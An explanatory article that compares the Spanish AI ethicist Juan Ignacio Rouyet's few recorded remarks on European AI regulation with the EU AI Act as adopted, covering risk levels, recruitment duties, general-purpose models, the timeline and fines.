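# Juan Ignacio Rouyet on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

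## Who Rouyet is and what the AI Act regulates

Juan Ignacio Rouyet is a Spanish engineer, consultant and university teacher, and president of We The Humans, a think tank on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He writes and speaks about how people should use AI, and he has commented at least once on the European Union's plan to regulate it. That plan became the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the EU adopted in 2024 as its general law on AI. The Act bans a few uses of AI, allows others under strict conditions and leaves most unrestricted. A separate chapter covers the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

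Rouyet's only known comments on the law appear in a short passage of one newspaper report. They concern the European Commission's proposal, which differed in several respects from the text the EU later adopted.

### Rouyet's career

Most public information about Rouyet's work comes from short biographies. In *Juan Ignacio Rouyet* (2021), a first-person speaker profile for the Spanish technology fair DES, he said he had a doctorate in computer science and telecommunications engineering and described himself as "first and foremost a digital humanist". At the time he was director of delivery at the consultancy Quint. He also directed a master's degree in technological entrepreneurship at UNIR, a Spanish online university, and wrote for the magazine Digital Biz.

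A later biography, which accompanies his twelve-minute TEDx talk at Nebrija University in Madrid, lists the same posts at Quint, UNIR and the think tank We The Humans, as well as columns for esglobal, a Spanish publication on international affairs. In *Estupidez artificial* ("artificial stupidity"), Rouyet (2023) suggested that people might do better to ask how they can be ethical with AI than to ask the common question of whether AI is ethical. We The Humans promotes social debate about AI and supports organisations in adopting ethical practices, according to *We The Humans*, a page by aivancity, a French school that is one of the think tank's partners.

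Quint no longer exists under that name. The firm had more than 300 consultants in the Netherlands, Spain and Asia when it joined the Swiss AWK Group and the German Ginkgo Management Consulting in 2021 (Consultingpoint, *Ginkgo Management Consulting & AWK Group grows*). The three companies formally took the name Eraneos in January 2023 (Consultingpoint, *AWK Group, Ginkgo and Quint adopt new Eraneos brand*). It is unclear whether Rouyet stayed on. The TEDx page shows the year 2023 and still places him at Quint, but its biography may predate the new brand. None of these descriptions is recent enough to establish which posts he holds in late 2026.

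The question of Rouyet's employer matters because Eraneos has published its own guide to the Act for Spanish companies and public bodies, *La Ley de la IA de la UE* (2024). Four employees signed it, including Antonio Rodríguez, the head of data and AI at Eraneos Iberia, but Rouyet did not. The guide shows how a consultancy explains the Act to clients. It isn't evidence of Rouyet's opinions.

### The law's path to adoption, and Rouyet's place in it

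The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, one day after the date on Rouyet's speaker profile. Such a proposal becomes law only when the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agree on a common text. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who led the drafting, said in an interview with the Spanish business school IESE (*La IA en Europa*, 2024) that this took about three years.

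Rouyet's comment is from this period. It appears in an undated report by the Ecuadorian newspaper El Comercio, which also interviewed a researcher from Spain's national research council. Rouyet said the Commission was proposing a framework with four levels of risk, from "minimal" to "unacceptable", and gave an example of a use that the top level would forbid. The newspaper paraphrased most of this, so the exact wording may not be his.

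The report probably dates from late 2022. It puts the price of Tesla's humanoid robot at about 20,000 dollars, which Elon Musk suggested at a company event at the end of September 2022. It also presents machines that write better than people as a forecast and doesn't mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. These are only clues, since a later article could have repeated the price. It is more certain that the law was still a proposal, because the report describes the four levels as something the Commission "proposes".

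Negotiators from the Council and Parliament reached a political agreement in December 2023, while Spain held the Council's rotating presidency. Martín and Romero (2024), in *Reglamento europeo sobre la IA*, described the technology industry's reaction as positive. The law firm ECIJA (2023) noted that Parliament and the Council still had to formally approve the agreement before it could become law.

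Spanish commentary from the following months gives different dates for the adoption because writers had different steps in mind. Pérez-Llorca's *La primera regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial ya está aquí* (2024) dates it to 13 March 2024, the day Parliament voted. Another law firm's note, CMS's *Reglamento IA de la Unión Europea* (2024), correctly described the Council's adoption as still pending in April. The Council adopted the regulation in May. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July (Davara Fernández de Marcos, *Practical summary of the Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, 2025). It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to apply later.

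The table sets Rouyet's dated public record against these stages.

| Stage of the law | Date | Rouyet's public record |
|---|---|---|
| Eve of the proposal | 20 April 2021 | DES speaker profile, with no mention of regulation |
| Proposal under negotiation | Probably late 2022 | Remarks on the four risk levels in El Comercio |
| Final year of negotiation | 2023 | TEDx talk, whose published description does not touch on regulation |
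| Political agreement | December 2023 | No known comment |
| Adoption | March to July 2024 | No known comment |
| Amendment, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 | From November 2025 | No known comment |

The list is probably incomplete. Rouyet's columns for Digital Biz and esglobal are the most likely place to find a view on the later stages, and a twelve-minute talk can cover more than its description mentions. But the evidence so far is not enough to attribute any opinion about the adopted Act to Rouyet.

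### What the Act covers

Mazzini told IESE that even experts disagree about what counts as AI, which is a problem for a law that has to define its subject precisely. Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition covers a program that learned from past applications how to rank new ones, but the inference requirement excludes a program that only follows rules a person wrote out in full.

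The Act applies to those who sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and to organisations in the EU that use such systems professionally. It also applies to companies elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU. For example, a firm outside Europe that uses AI to score job applicants for an employer in Madrid is covered even if its servers are outside Europe. The Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses, systems built solely for scientific research, or people's private, non-professional use.

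Mazzini justified having a single European law largely in terms of the internal market. Goods and services are supposed to move freely among the member states, and twenty-seven different sets of AI rules would have created barriers between them. Common rules would also give companies legal certainty, and minimum standards of safety and non-discrimination would give customers a reason to trust what they buy. The Act is thus partly fundamental rights protection and partly product regulation, which is why so much of it resembles the rules for machinery or medical devices.

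### The four risk levels

The strictness of the rules depends mainly on what an AI system is used for. The same technique can face almost no legal consequences when it filters spam but heavy supervision when it ranks job applicants. The Commission used four labels to present its proposal. Rouyet referred to these labels, and most guides to the adopted Act still use them.

**Unacceptable risk** covers the practices that Article 5 prohibits. One example is social scoring, which rates people over time on their behaviour or personal traits. It is prohibited when the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. Mazzini distinguished this from established practices such as credit scoring, which remain legal.

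**High risk** covers systems that the Act permits only under strict duries, and recruitment software is the standard example. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and migration. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to infer someone's traits, habits or likely behaviour. Mazzini said that most of the Act's provisions concern the high-risk class and that this class places the largest burden on companies.

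**Limited risk** is the risk that people don't know what they are dealing with. The usual example is a customer-service chatbot, where the main requirement is to tell people they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

**Minimal risk** covers all other systems, such as spam filters. The Act sets no specific requirements for them but encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

The four labels are a convenient summary but do not exactly match the law's structure. Mazzini himself counted three categories in the interview, leaving out the last because it has hardly any rules. The levels can also overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants can be a high-risk system and also have to disclose that it is a machine.

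Guides to the Act may also cite old article numbers. Eraneos's guide places limited risk under Article 52 and minimal risk under Article 69, the numbers used in the 2021 proposal. The corresponding rules are in Articles 50 and 95 of the adopted Act. The guide is dated September 2024 but describes the law as not yet in force, so parts of it were evidently out of date when it was published.

### Providers and deployers

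A company that has classified its system also needs to know its own role. Article 3 defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. An organisation that builds a system and puts it into service for its own use under its own name is also a provider. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.

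If a software company develops a tool that ranks CVs and sells it to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. An applicant who uses a chatbot at home to polish a cover letter is neither. The 2021 proposal called deployers "users", and some Spanish guides, including the one from Eraneos, still use that word. This can confuse readers, because the applicant is also a user in everyday speech.

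Under Article 25, the supermarket chain legally becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on the high-risk tool or substantially modifies it. The same happens if it uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose, such as using a general chatbot to decide whom to hire. Providers have most of the duties, but Eraneos warns its clients that they must still assess their own use and can't just point to the manufacturer. Deployers are more relevant to a reader of Rouyet, since his TEDx talk was about the ethics of the people who use AI.

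### Why general-purpose models have their own chapter

Classifying AI systems by purpose is difficult when the model inside them has no particular purpose. The model behind ChatGPT can draft an advertisement, summarise a contract or assess a job application, and its developer may not know which of these a customer wants it for. Article 3 calls this a general-purpose AI model, which it defines as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. ChatGPT itself is an AI system, but the model inside it comes under the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models.

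The Commission's original proposal contained no rules for such models. Mazzini told IESE that Parliament and the Council decided to add some after ChatGPT appeared, with different approaches, and that the subject caused much debate in the final negotiations. This simplifies the history slightly. The Council's members had been discussing provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out, and the Council included some in its negotiating position of December 2022, but ChatGPT's success made the question much harder to put off.

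The compromise has two tiers. One set of rules applies to all general-purpose models, and additional rules apply to those that pose a "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Mazzini said that the negotiators found only one reasonably clear criterion for separating the tiers, the amount of computation used in training, and that a US executive order of October 2023 had influenced the choice. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

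Mazzini defended the measure as a kind of combined parameter, since it reflects both the size of a model and the quantity of its training data. A common rule of thumb shows what he meant. For the usual kind of language model, training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data):

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

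Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the total to 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and a threshold that singled out the largest models in 2023 will cover more models as training runs grow. The Commission can therefore change the threshold, and it can also place a model in the upper tier on other grounds, such as its number of users.

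None of this was in the proposal Rouyet described. His remark about four levels fairly summarized the Commission's plan, but it predates the final rules on general-purpose models, so it cannot be a judgement on them.

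## Rouyet's examples of risk, tested against the law

El Comercio reports two examples from Rouyet of how AI can intrude on a person's life. In the first, a government uses AI to learn more about a citizen. Rouyet placed this in the top risk level, where uses would be banned completely. In the second, an apparently harmless browser works out whether someone goes more often to bookshops or to bars, but the newspaper doesn't give a risk level for it. Under the adopted Act, the government example is sometimes illegal but often not, and the browser normally falls into the lowest risk level.

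### A government that gets to know a citizen

The nearest provision in Article 5 is the ban on social scoring. Rouyet's example meets part of it, since a government that wants to know a citizen better will evaluate that person and will almost certainly need data on behaviour or character to do so. But the ban also requires that the scoring take place over a period of time and lead to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the source of the data. The example mentions neither. Suppose a city council scores residents for two years on parking fines, library loans and noise complaints, then refuses nursery places to families with low scores. That meets every condition, because late library books have nothing to do with childcare. The ban would be much harder to apply to a council that computed the same scores but never acted on them.

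The Commission's proposal already banned social scoring only where it led to harmful treatment, so later negotiations do not explain the difference. Rouyet, or the journalist who paraphrased him, more likely shortened the practice to its most recognisable feature. The mention of a government fits the proposal, which covered scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. The adopted text also covers private companies, so the example is narrower than the law on this point.

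Other parts of Article 5 come closer to what Rouyet described, because they forbid the inference itself, regardless of how the result is used. An AI system may not use biometric data, such as a facial image, to deduce a person's race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work. The law firm Fieldfisher, in slides on the prohibited practices, gives the example of a system that deduces people's religion from their tattoos or face and assigns them a level of risk. The system would be banned even if it assigned no level of risk. Article 5 also forbids using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, so a government that used AI to learn about its citizens in either of these ways would be breaking the law.

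Like Rouyet, others describe the bans loosely. Fieldfisher illustrates the ban on real-time facial recognition in public spaces with a museum that turns away visitors who have written bad reviews. That ban concerns law enforcement, so it would not ordinarily cover a museum, though the museum might well be breaking data protection law. Eraneos lists "indiscriminate surveillance" and large-scale disinformation as prohibited uses, but Article 5 names neither.

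Most of what governments do with personal data is outside these bans, as some typical cases show.

| Government use of AI | Status under the Act | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring residents on everyday conduct and refusing them an unrelated service | Prohibited | Article 5, social scoring |
| Predicting from personality traits alone that someone will commit a crime | Prohibited | Article 5, crime prediction |
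| Assessing whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits | High-risk | Annex III, essential services |
| Profiling suspects during a criminal investigation | High-risk | Annex III, law enforcement |
| Examining a visa or asylum application | High-risk | Annex III, migration |
| Choosing tax returns for an administrative check, from declared income | Allowed, normally without special duties | No entry in Annex III |
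| Suggesting books to a public library's members from their past loans | Allowed without special duties | No entry in Annex III |
| Building a file on a citizen for national security | Outside the Act | Article 2 |

Taken literally, Rouyet's example would forbid almost everything in the table, including the library's suggestions. The Act permits the high-risk uses, subject to strict duties. Given his concern, the largest gap is national security. Intelligence services have more reason than most public bodies to compile information about individual citizens, and the Act does not apply when they do so for national security.

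Laws other than the AI Act can still limit government profiling. In February 2020, more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

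### A browser that can tell bookshops from bars

The newspaper uses the Spanish word *navegador*, which usually means a web browser but can also mean a satellite-navigation device. A navigation app would suit an example about visits to places, and the article mentions navigation and geolocation as everyday uses of AI. The legal answer is much the same for either meaning.

If the software learns from a person's searches or journeys and infers their tastes and character, it is an AI system under Article 3. The social scoring ban applies only if the resulting profile leads to the kind of bad treatment described above. Annex III does not list browsers, maps or general advertising, so the software isn't high-risk.

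The Act's rule on profiling only removes an exemption for systems that Annex III already lists, so it does not make every system that profiles people high-risk. The transparency duties in Article 50 do not apply to the browser, since they concern such things as chatbots, synthetic content and emotion recognition, not inferring that someone likes bars. The browser is therefore a minimal-risk system, like a spam filter. Eraneos would probably place it one level higher, because its guide lists personalised content on streaming services under limited risk, but Article 50 contains no transparency duty for such content.

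The classification depends on what the profile is used for. Software that uses someone's taste for bars to decide whether to show them a job advertisement is high-risk, because Annex III lists targeted job advertisements. The same is true if a bank uses the profile to assess creditworthiness, or an insurer uses it to price health insurance. A company that scored people on their nights out and then refused them something unrelated could be practising prohibited social scoring.

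In all these cases the software has learned the same thing about the same person. According to El Comercio, Rouyet's complaint was that such knowledge directly affects people's freedom and privacy. The Act mostly regulates how people use that knowledge, so it does not address his complaint well.

Data protection law applies earlier, when a company collects the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their preferences, interests, behaviour and movements. Rouyet's browser example fits this definition almost exactly. The company behind the browser needs a legal basis for the profile, often consent. It must tell people what it is doing and collect no more data than it needs. People can ask for a copy of their data and object to its use. If they object to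 its use for direct marketing, the company must stop. A separate EU directive on electronic privacy requires consent before a website stores non-essential cookies on someone's device.

Regular visits to some bookshops, such as religious or gay ones, can reveal a person's beliefs or sexual orientation. The GDPR forbids companies to process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in August 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly.

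### Pedro Meseguer's reply

Pedro Meseguer, the researcher from Spain's national research council whom El Comercio also interviewed, shared some of the concern, saying that people were losing their anonymity. But he thought clear legislation could neutralise such fears if it specified how companies must treat the personal data these applications collect, and if someone enforced it.

Europe already had much of that legislation. If the article dates from late 2022, the GDPR had applied for more than four years, so the harder part of Meseguer's remedy was enforcement. At the end of 2021, for example, the French data protection authority fined Google 150 million euros because its sites made cookies harder to refuse than to accept. A fine like this can give people a fairer choice, but companies can still legally build a profile of anyone who accepts the cookies. This may not have satisfied Rouyet,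 but the newspaper printed no response from him, and he may have agreed with Meseguer's remedy.

Meseguer said that AI, like any other technology, can be "neutral", while Rouyet called it "very powerful" because it identifies patterns and learns, and said that its uses were unlimited "and unsuspected". One could object that a law that classifies AI by listed uses will miss the ones nobody has thought of, but Rouyet did not make this objection to the Act. The Act partly addresses the problem by requiring the Commission to review Article 5 and Annex III every year. The Commission can add new high-risk uses without a new law, but only in areas that Annex III already covers, and a new prohibition needs the consent of Parliament and the Council.

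### How to be ethical with AI

In his TEDx talk, Rouyet turned from the ethics of AI to the ethics of the people who use it. According to the talk's description, people commonly worry about AI because it seems to be like us.

A remark in El Comercio suggests why he shifts the question this way. He recalled "The Next Rembrandt", a portrait that software produced in Rembrandt's style after learning the patterns in his work. Rouyet said the AI was not creative, because "it painted what they told it to". One can infer that if a machine only carries out what people want from it, the responsibility stays with them. This inference agrees with his 2021 profile for DES, where he warned that people must think about what they want from technology or machines will do the thinking for them.

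El Comercio also uses the phrase "artificial stupidity" in its article, to describe machines that repeat human errors, such as an application that identified two Black people in a picture as apes. The newspaper doesn't attribute the phrase to Rouyet, so its use of the phrase is weak evidence of what he meant in the talk.

Someone can believe that people should use AI ethically and also want strict rules for it, so none of this amounts to a claim that law is inadequate. The Act itself regulates part of how people use AI. It binds organisations that use AI professionally and, as adopted in 2024, requires them to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough for their work. Fieldfisher notes that this duty began to apply on the same day as the prohibitions. When a recruiter accepts a machine's ranking without looking at it, the problem is therefore legal as well as ethical.

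Private users have no such duties, even if they use a chatbot carelessly. According to the biography published with the talk, Rouyet works for technology that makes people "kinder, more joyful, more artistic". A law that classifies risks can forbid some of the worst uses of AI, but it cannot bring this about.

The AI Act itself encourages voluntary codes of conduct, so the ethical work that We The Humans does with organisations would be useful even if Rouyet, its president, thought the Act entirely adequate. That work therefore does not show that he finds the law insufficient. No known column or book by Rouyet, or text from We The Humans, directly addresses whether he does, although one may exist.

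### Who gets to use the technology

Rouyet's remarks on inequality raise a different problem. He told El Comercio that the gaps new technologies create would keep growing. He wondered whether Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was thinking of bringing the metaverse, the company's planned virtual world, to Sierra Leone, and whether Tesla had the Ethiopian market in mind for its humanoid robot. At the price the newspaper gave, the robot would have cost roughly twenty times Ethiopia's 2022 economic output per person.

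Here Rouyet himself concludes that inequality will increase. The newspaper does not report him saying that the EU's law should prevent this or that it had failed to. But it follows from his examples that a law like the AI Act could do little about them, because Sierra Leone and Ethiopia are outside the EU and the Act does not require companies to sell to anyone or lower their prices. Eraneos summarises the law's main aims as protecting EU citizens, building public trust, giving companies legal clarity and keeping Europe competitive, and does not include wider access in poorer countries.

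The Act can address inequality when an AI system treats people unfairly. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and Article 5 prohibits AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to poverty, age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. These rules could help a job applicant in Seville whom an AI system ranks low because of her background, but not someone in Freetown who has no access to AI.

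### An explicit verdict of "insufficient"

The Spanish legal scholar Díaz Galán (2025) makes the judgement missing from Rouyet's remarks, calling the Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI "decisive" but "insufficient" steps in *La regulación jurídica de la inteligencia artificial (IA) en Europa*. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. The convention is also open to countries outside the EU.

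Díaz Galán, who teaches international law at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid, judges whether the law is sufficient by how completely it covers AI. She writes in her introduction that international law is gradually filling its gaps but is not yet fully satisfactory, because the technology keeps changing and affects one field of law after another, from human rights and armed conflict to trade and state responsibility. Further regulation could in principle fill those gaps, but Rouyet's talk concerns people's own conduct, which would remain an issue even if the regulation were complete.

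The two are closest on global inequality. Díaz Galán observes that the United Nations' 2030 Agenda, its development plan from 2015, mentions the digital divide only in passing and does not mention AI. She also cites a 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI and sustainable development, which encourages governments to develop rules for safe and reliable systems. The resolution calls for closing AI divides between and within countries, so it addresses Rouyet's question about Sierra Leone more directly than the AI Act does. However, resolutions of this kind are not binding.

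## What the law asks of Spanish organisations

Rouyet has made no known statement about companies' duties under the AI Act, high-risk systems, or ChatGPT and similar models, so this account of what the Act means for Spanish organisations starts from the law itself. Recruitment is a good example because almost every organisation hires people and the full set of high-risk duties applies.

Suppose a Spanish supermarket chain receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs. It buys a CV-scoring tool from a software company, and its recruiters read only the 200 highest-scoring CVs. Annex III lists tools that filter or evaluate job applicants, and the exemption for minor tasks does not apply, because scoring people on their personal data is profiling. *I Barómetro sobre IA Responsable en las empresas en España* (2026), a survey by Forética, a Spanish business association for sustainability, describes the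 Act's requirements on data governance, human oversight, robustness and traceability as demanding. The software company, as provider, and the chain, as deployer, share responsibility for meeting these requirements.

| Duty | Software company (provider) | Supermarket chain (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Looks for risks, reduces them and tests the tool | Monitors the tool in use, reports risks and stops using it if necessary |
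| Data quality | Checks the training and test data for errors and bias | Checks that the data it enters are relevant, where it controls them |
| Documentation | Keeps technical documentation for ten years and writes instructions for customers | Follows the instructions and keeps the tool's automatic logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the tool so that people can understand and overrule it | Assigns trained staff with the authority to overrule it |
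| Registration | Registers itself and the tool in an EU database | None for a private company, but a public body must register its use |

### The software company's duties

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the tool is in use. The company lists the ways the tool could harm applicants, estimates how likely and serious each one is, and changes the design where it can. For example, a tool that marks applicants down for gaps in employment will tend to mark down women who stopped work to look after children. The company could remove that feature and test the tool again. It also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a busy recruiter treating the score as the decision. No design fully prevents that, so the company must at least warn its customers.

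The requirements in Article 10 for data and bias checks are less precise than they look. The data must represent the people the tool will assess and be as complete and free of errors as possible. The company must also check for bias. Suppose it tests the tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications, and the tool shortlists 20% of the men and 12% of the women. The rate for women is then 0.6 times the rate for men. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring, but the Act contains no such number. The company has to decide what difference it can defend, which gives it flexibility but little certainty.

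Some of these tests need sensitive data. For example, the company may have to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority. Article 10 makes a narrow exception that lets the company use such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. The company must delete the data afterwards.

The technical documentation has to explain how the tool works, where its data came from and how the company tested it. The company writes this documentation for the authorities, and gives customers instructions that describe the tool's accuracy, its known risks and the oversight it needs. Article 14 requires the company to design the tool so that people can interpret its output and disregard it. A screen that shows only "61 out of 100" would make this difficult, because a recruiter cannot sensibly disagree with a score given without reasons.

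Before selling a recruitment tool, a company assesses its own quality system and documentation, signs a declaration that the tool complies with the Act, and adds the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods. No outside inspector has to approve the tool. This keeps costs down, but it also means an authority may not see the evidence until an applicant complains.

### The supermarket chain's duties

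Cuatrecasas' *Reglamento (UE) de IA* (2024), a practical guide by a Spanish law firm, has separate chapters on the main duties of providers and deployers. Deployers have fewer duties, but one of them, human oversight, can be the hardest of all to carry out well. In the example, recruiters never open 1,800 of the 2,000 applications, so they can overrule the tool only by rejecting applicants it scored highly. The chain could have them read a random sample of the low-scoring CVs, which would also show whether the tool was making mistakes. The Act does not prescribe this, but it's hard to see how oversight could protect the rejected applicants without something similar.

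The chain must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. If it uses such a system on its own employees, for instance to choose whom to promote, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. Since 2021 the Workers' Statute, Spain's basic employment law, has gone further in one respect by giving works councils the right to know the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to employment.

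A rejected applicant may also have the right, under Article 86 of the Act, to a clear explanation of the tool's role in the decision. Data protection law may be a bigger problem for the chain. With some exceptions, the GDPR forbids organisations from making significant decisions about people by automated means alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to the 1,800 applications that no person reads.

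Public bodies have more obligations. A city council that used the same tool to hire staff would have to register its use and assess the possible effects on fundamental rights before it started. The supermarket chain does not have to make that assessment, though it will probably need a similar one under the GDPR.

### When staff use ChatGPT

A supermarket chain whose staff use ChatGPT has none of the duties in the chapter on general-purpose models, which fall on the model's developer, in this case OpenAI. Under Article 53 a developer must document how it trained and tested the model, give technical information to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses a systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the developer to test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious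 incidents and protect the model from attack.

Adapting a model to its own needs is also unlikely to make the chain a provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold would be 8 × 10²⁴. If the chain trained this model further on 50 million tokens of its own documents, it would use about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

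The chain's duties depend on what its staff use the chatbot for. A recruiter who has ChatGPT draft a job advertisement does not create a high-risk system, so the chain has only the duty to train staff, which the Commission proposed weakening in November 2025. But if the chain adopts ChatGPT as its tool for ranking applicants, Article 25 makes it the provider of a high-risk system.

The chain would then have to document and test a system whose training data it has never seen. The original provider must normally supply information to help, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. In that case the chain may have no realistic way to comply, and its safest policy is to forbid such rankings. It is less clear whether one recruiter who pastes in fifty CVs without permission would make the employer a provider, but that recruiter would be sending applicants' personal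 data to another company, which raises an immediate problem under the GDPR.

### When the duties begin

The original calendar ran to mid-2027, according to IESE's description alongside the interview with Mazzini. Recruitment tools were due to come under the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026. But the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

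The Commission wanted the duties to begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final deadline in each case. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and provisionally agreed on them in May 2026.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 text | Start date in the May 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
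| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The later dates apply only if the amendment has been formally adopted and published in the Official Journal. If that happened before August 2026, as the negotiators intended, the supermarket chain has about a year left to prepare. Otherwise, its duties have applied since 2 August. Companies should check the dates in the current consolidated text of the Act, since most guides give the old ones.

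Under Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make older systems comply by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline. A postponement therefore gives companies more time and also increases the number of older tools that may never have to comply.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

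### Supervision and fines in Spain

Spain created the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. The agency has published sixteen guides for companies, which draw on a Spanish pilot scheme for testing the high-risk duties. Its *Guía introductoria al Reglamento de IA* introduces newcomers to the law's scope, the high-risk duties, their start dates and the authorities that supervise them. Separate guides cover risk management, data, human oversight and technical documentation, so the software company in the example could work through them almost duty by duty. The guides are not binding, and following them does not guarantee compliance.

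The Act applies directly in Spain, but Spain needs its own law to divide supervision among its authorities and set the procedure for fines. The government approved a preliminary draft on 11 March 2025. The draft would make AESIA the general supervisor and leave some fields to existing bodies, such as the data protection agency for certain biometric systems. A preliminary draft must return to the cabinet and then pass parliament. The March 2025 approval is the last confirmed step, so the draft's details are not a safe basis for planning.

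The Act sets the maximum fines, which for prohibited practices are 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *La Unión Europea regula el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023), an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, gave the same top figure after the political agreement. Parliament had earlier asked for 40 million euros, but negotiators dropped that figure.

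Neglecting the high-risk duties is a lesser offence, with a maximum fine of 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. If the supermarket chain has a turnover of 800 million euros, it could pay at most 24 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies, so a software company with a turnover of 5 million euros could pay at most 150,000 euros. That is far less than the fines usually reported in the news, but it would still hurt a firm of that size.

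### How heavy the burden is

The Commission estimated the cost of compliance when it proposed the law in 2021. For a typical high-risk system worth 170,000 euros, it expected the provider to spend 6,000 to 7,000 euros on meeting the requirements and possibly another 3,000 to 7,500 on verification, together 5% to 9% of the system's value. It expected human oversight to cost the deployer 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year.

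These figures leave out many of the costs a new company would face. In a study for the Commission, the Brussels think tank CEPS and others estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost a company without one 193,000 to 330,000 euros. A large software firm probably has one already and, unlike a start-up with one product, can spread the cost over many products. The Act lets companies with fewer than ten employees meet this requirement in a simplified way, but a firm with thirty employees gets much less relief.

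The Spanish writer Suarez Puga (2026), in *¿Regular para innovar?* ("regulate in order to innovate?"), describes the law's two aims much as Mazzini did, as creating a single market for AI and protecting rights. The Act's preamble, in the text adopted by the European Parliament (2024), adds support for innovation. Under the preamble, member states may not restrict AI further unless the Act expressly allows it. This benefits the software company, which can document its tool once for the whole EU.

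In *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación*, a lecture given in Zaragoza, Casanovas (2025) rejects the idea that Europe must choose between regulation and innovation. Casanovas, who works at the same research institute as Pedro Meseguer, sees the responsible use of AI in research and education as a way to regulate it. This approach suits a university, which can teach its own students and staff, but is less help to a start-up that must pay for documentation before it has any customers. Even if the choice is false in principle, a particular duty may still cost more than it is worth.

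In 2026 the EU has tried to promote AI as well as regulate it. On 3 June the Commission presented a package on technological sovereignty that includes a proposed law on cloud computing and AI development. Forética sees it as support for Europe's ambition to lead in AI. Such measures could help Spanish developers, but they would not reduce the legal duties that apply to a recruitment tool.

In his remarks to El Comercio, Rouyet discusses privacy, creativity and inequality, but not what the law would cost companies. The biography published with his TEDx talk is slightly more relevant, since it describes his teaching at UNIR as leading students towards "sustainable and ethical entrepreneurship". This suggests that he thinks ethics and business are compatible, as Casanovas thinks regulation and innovation are. But an entrepreneur who agrees could still find ten years of record-keeping excessive.
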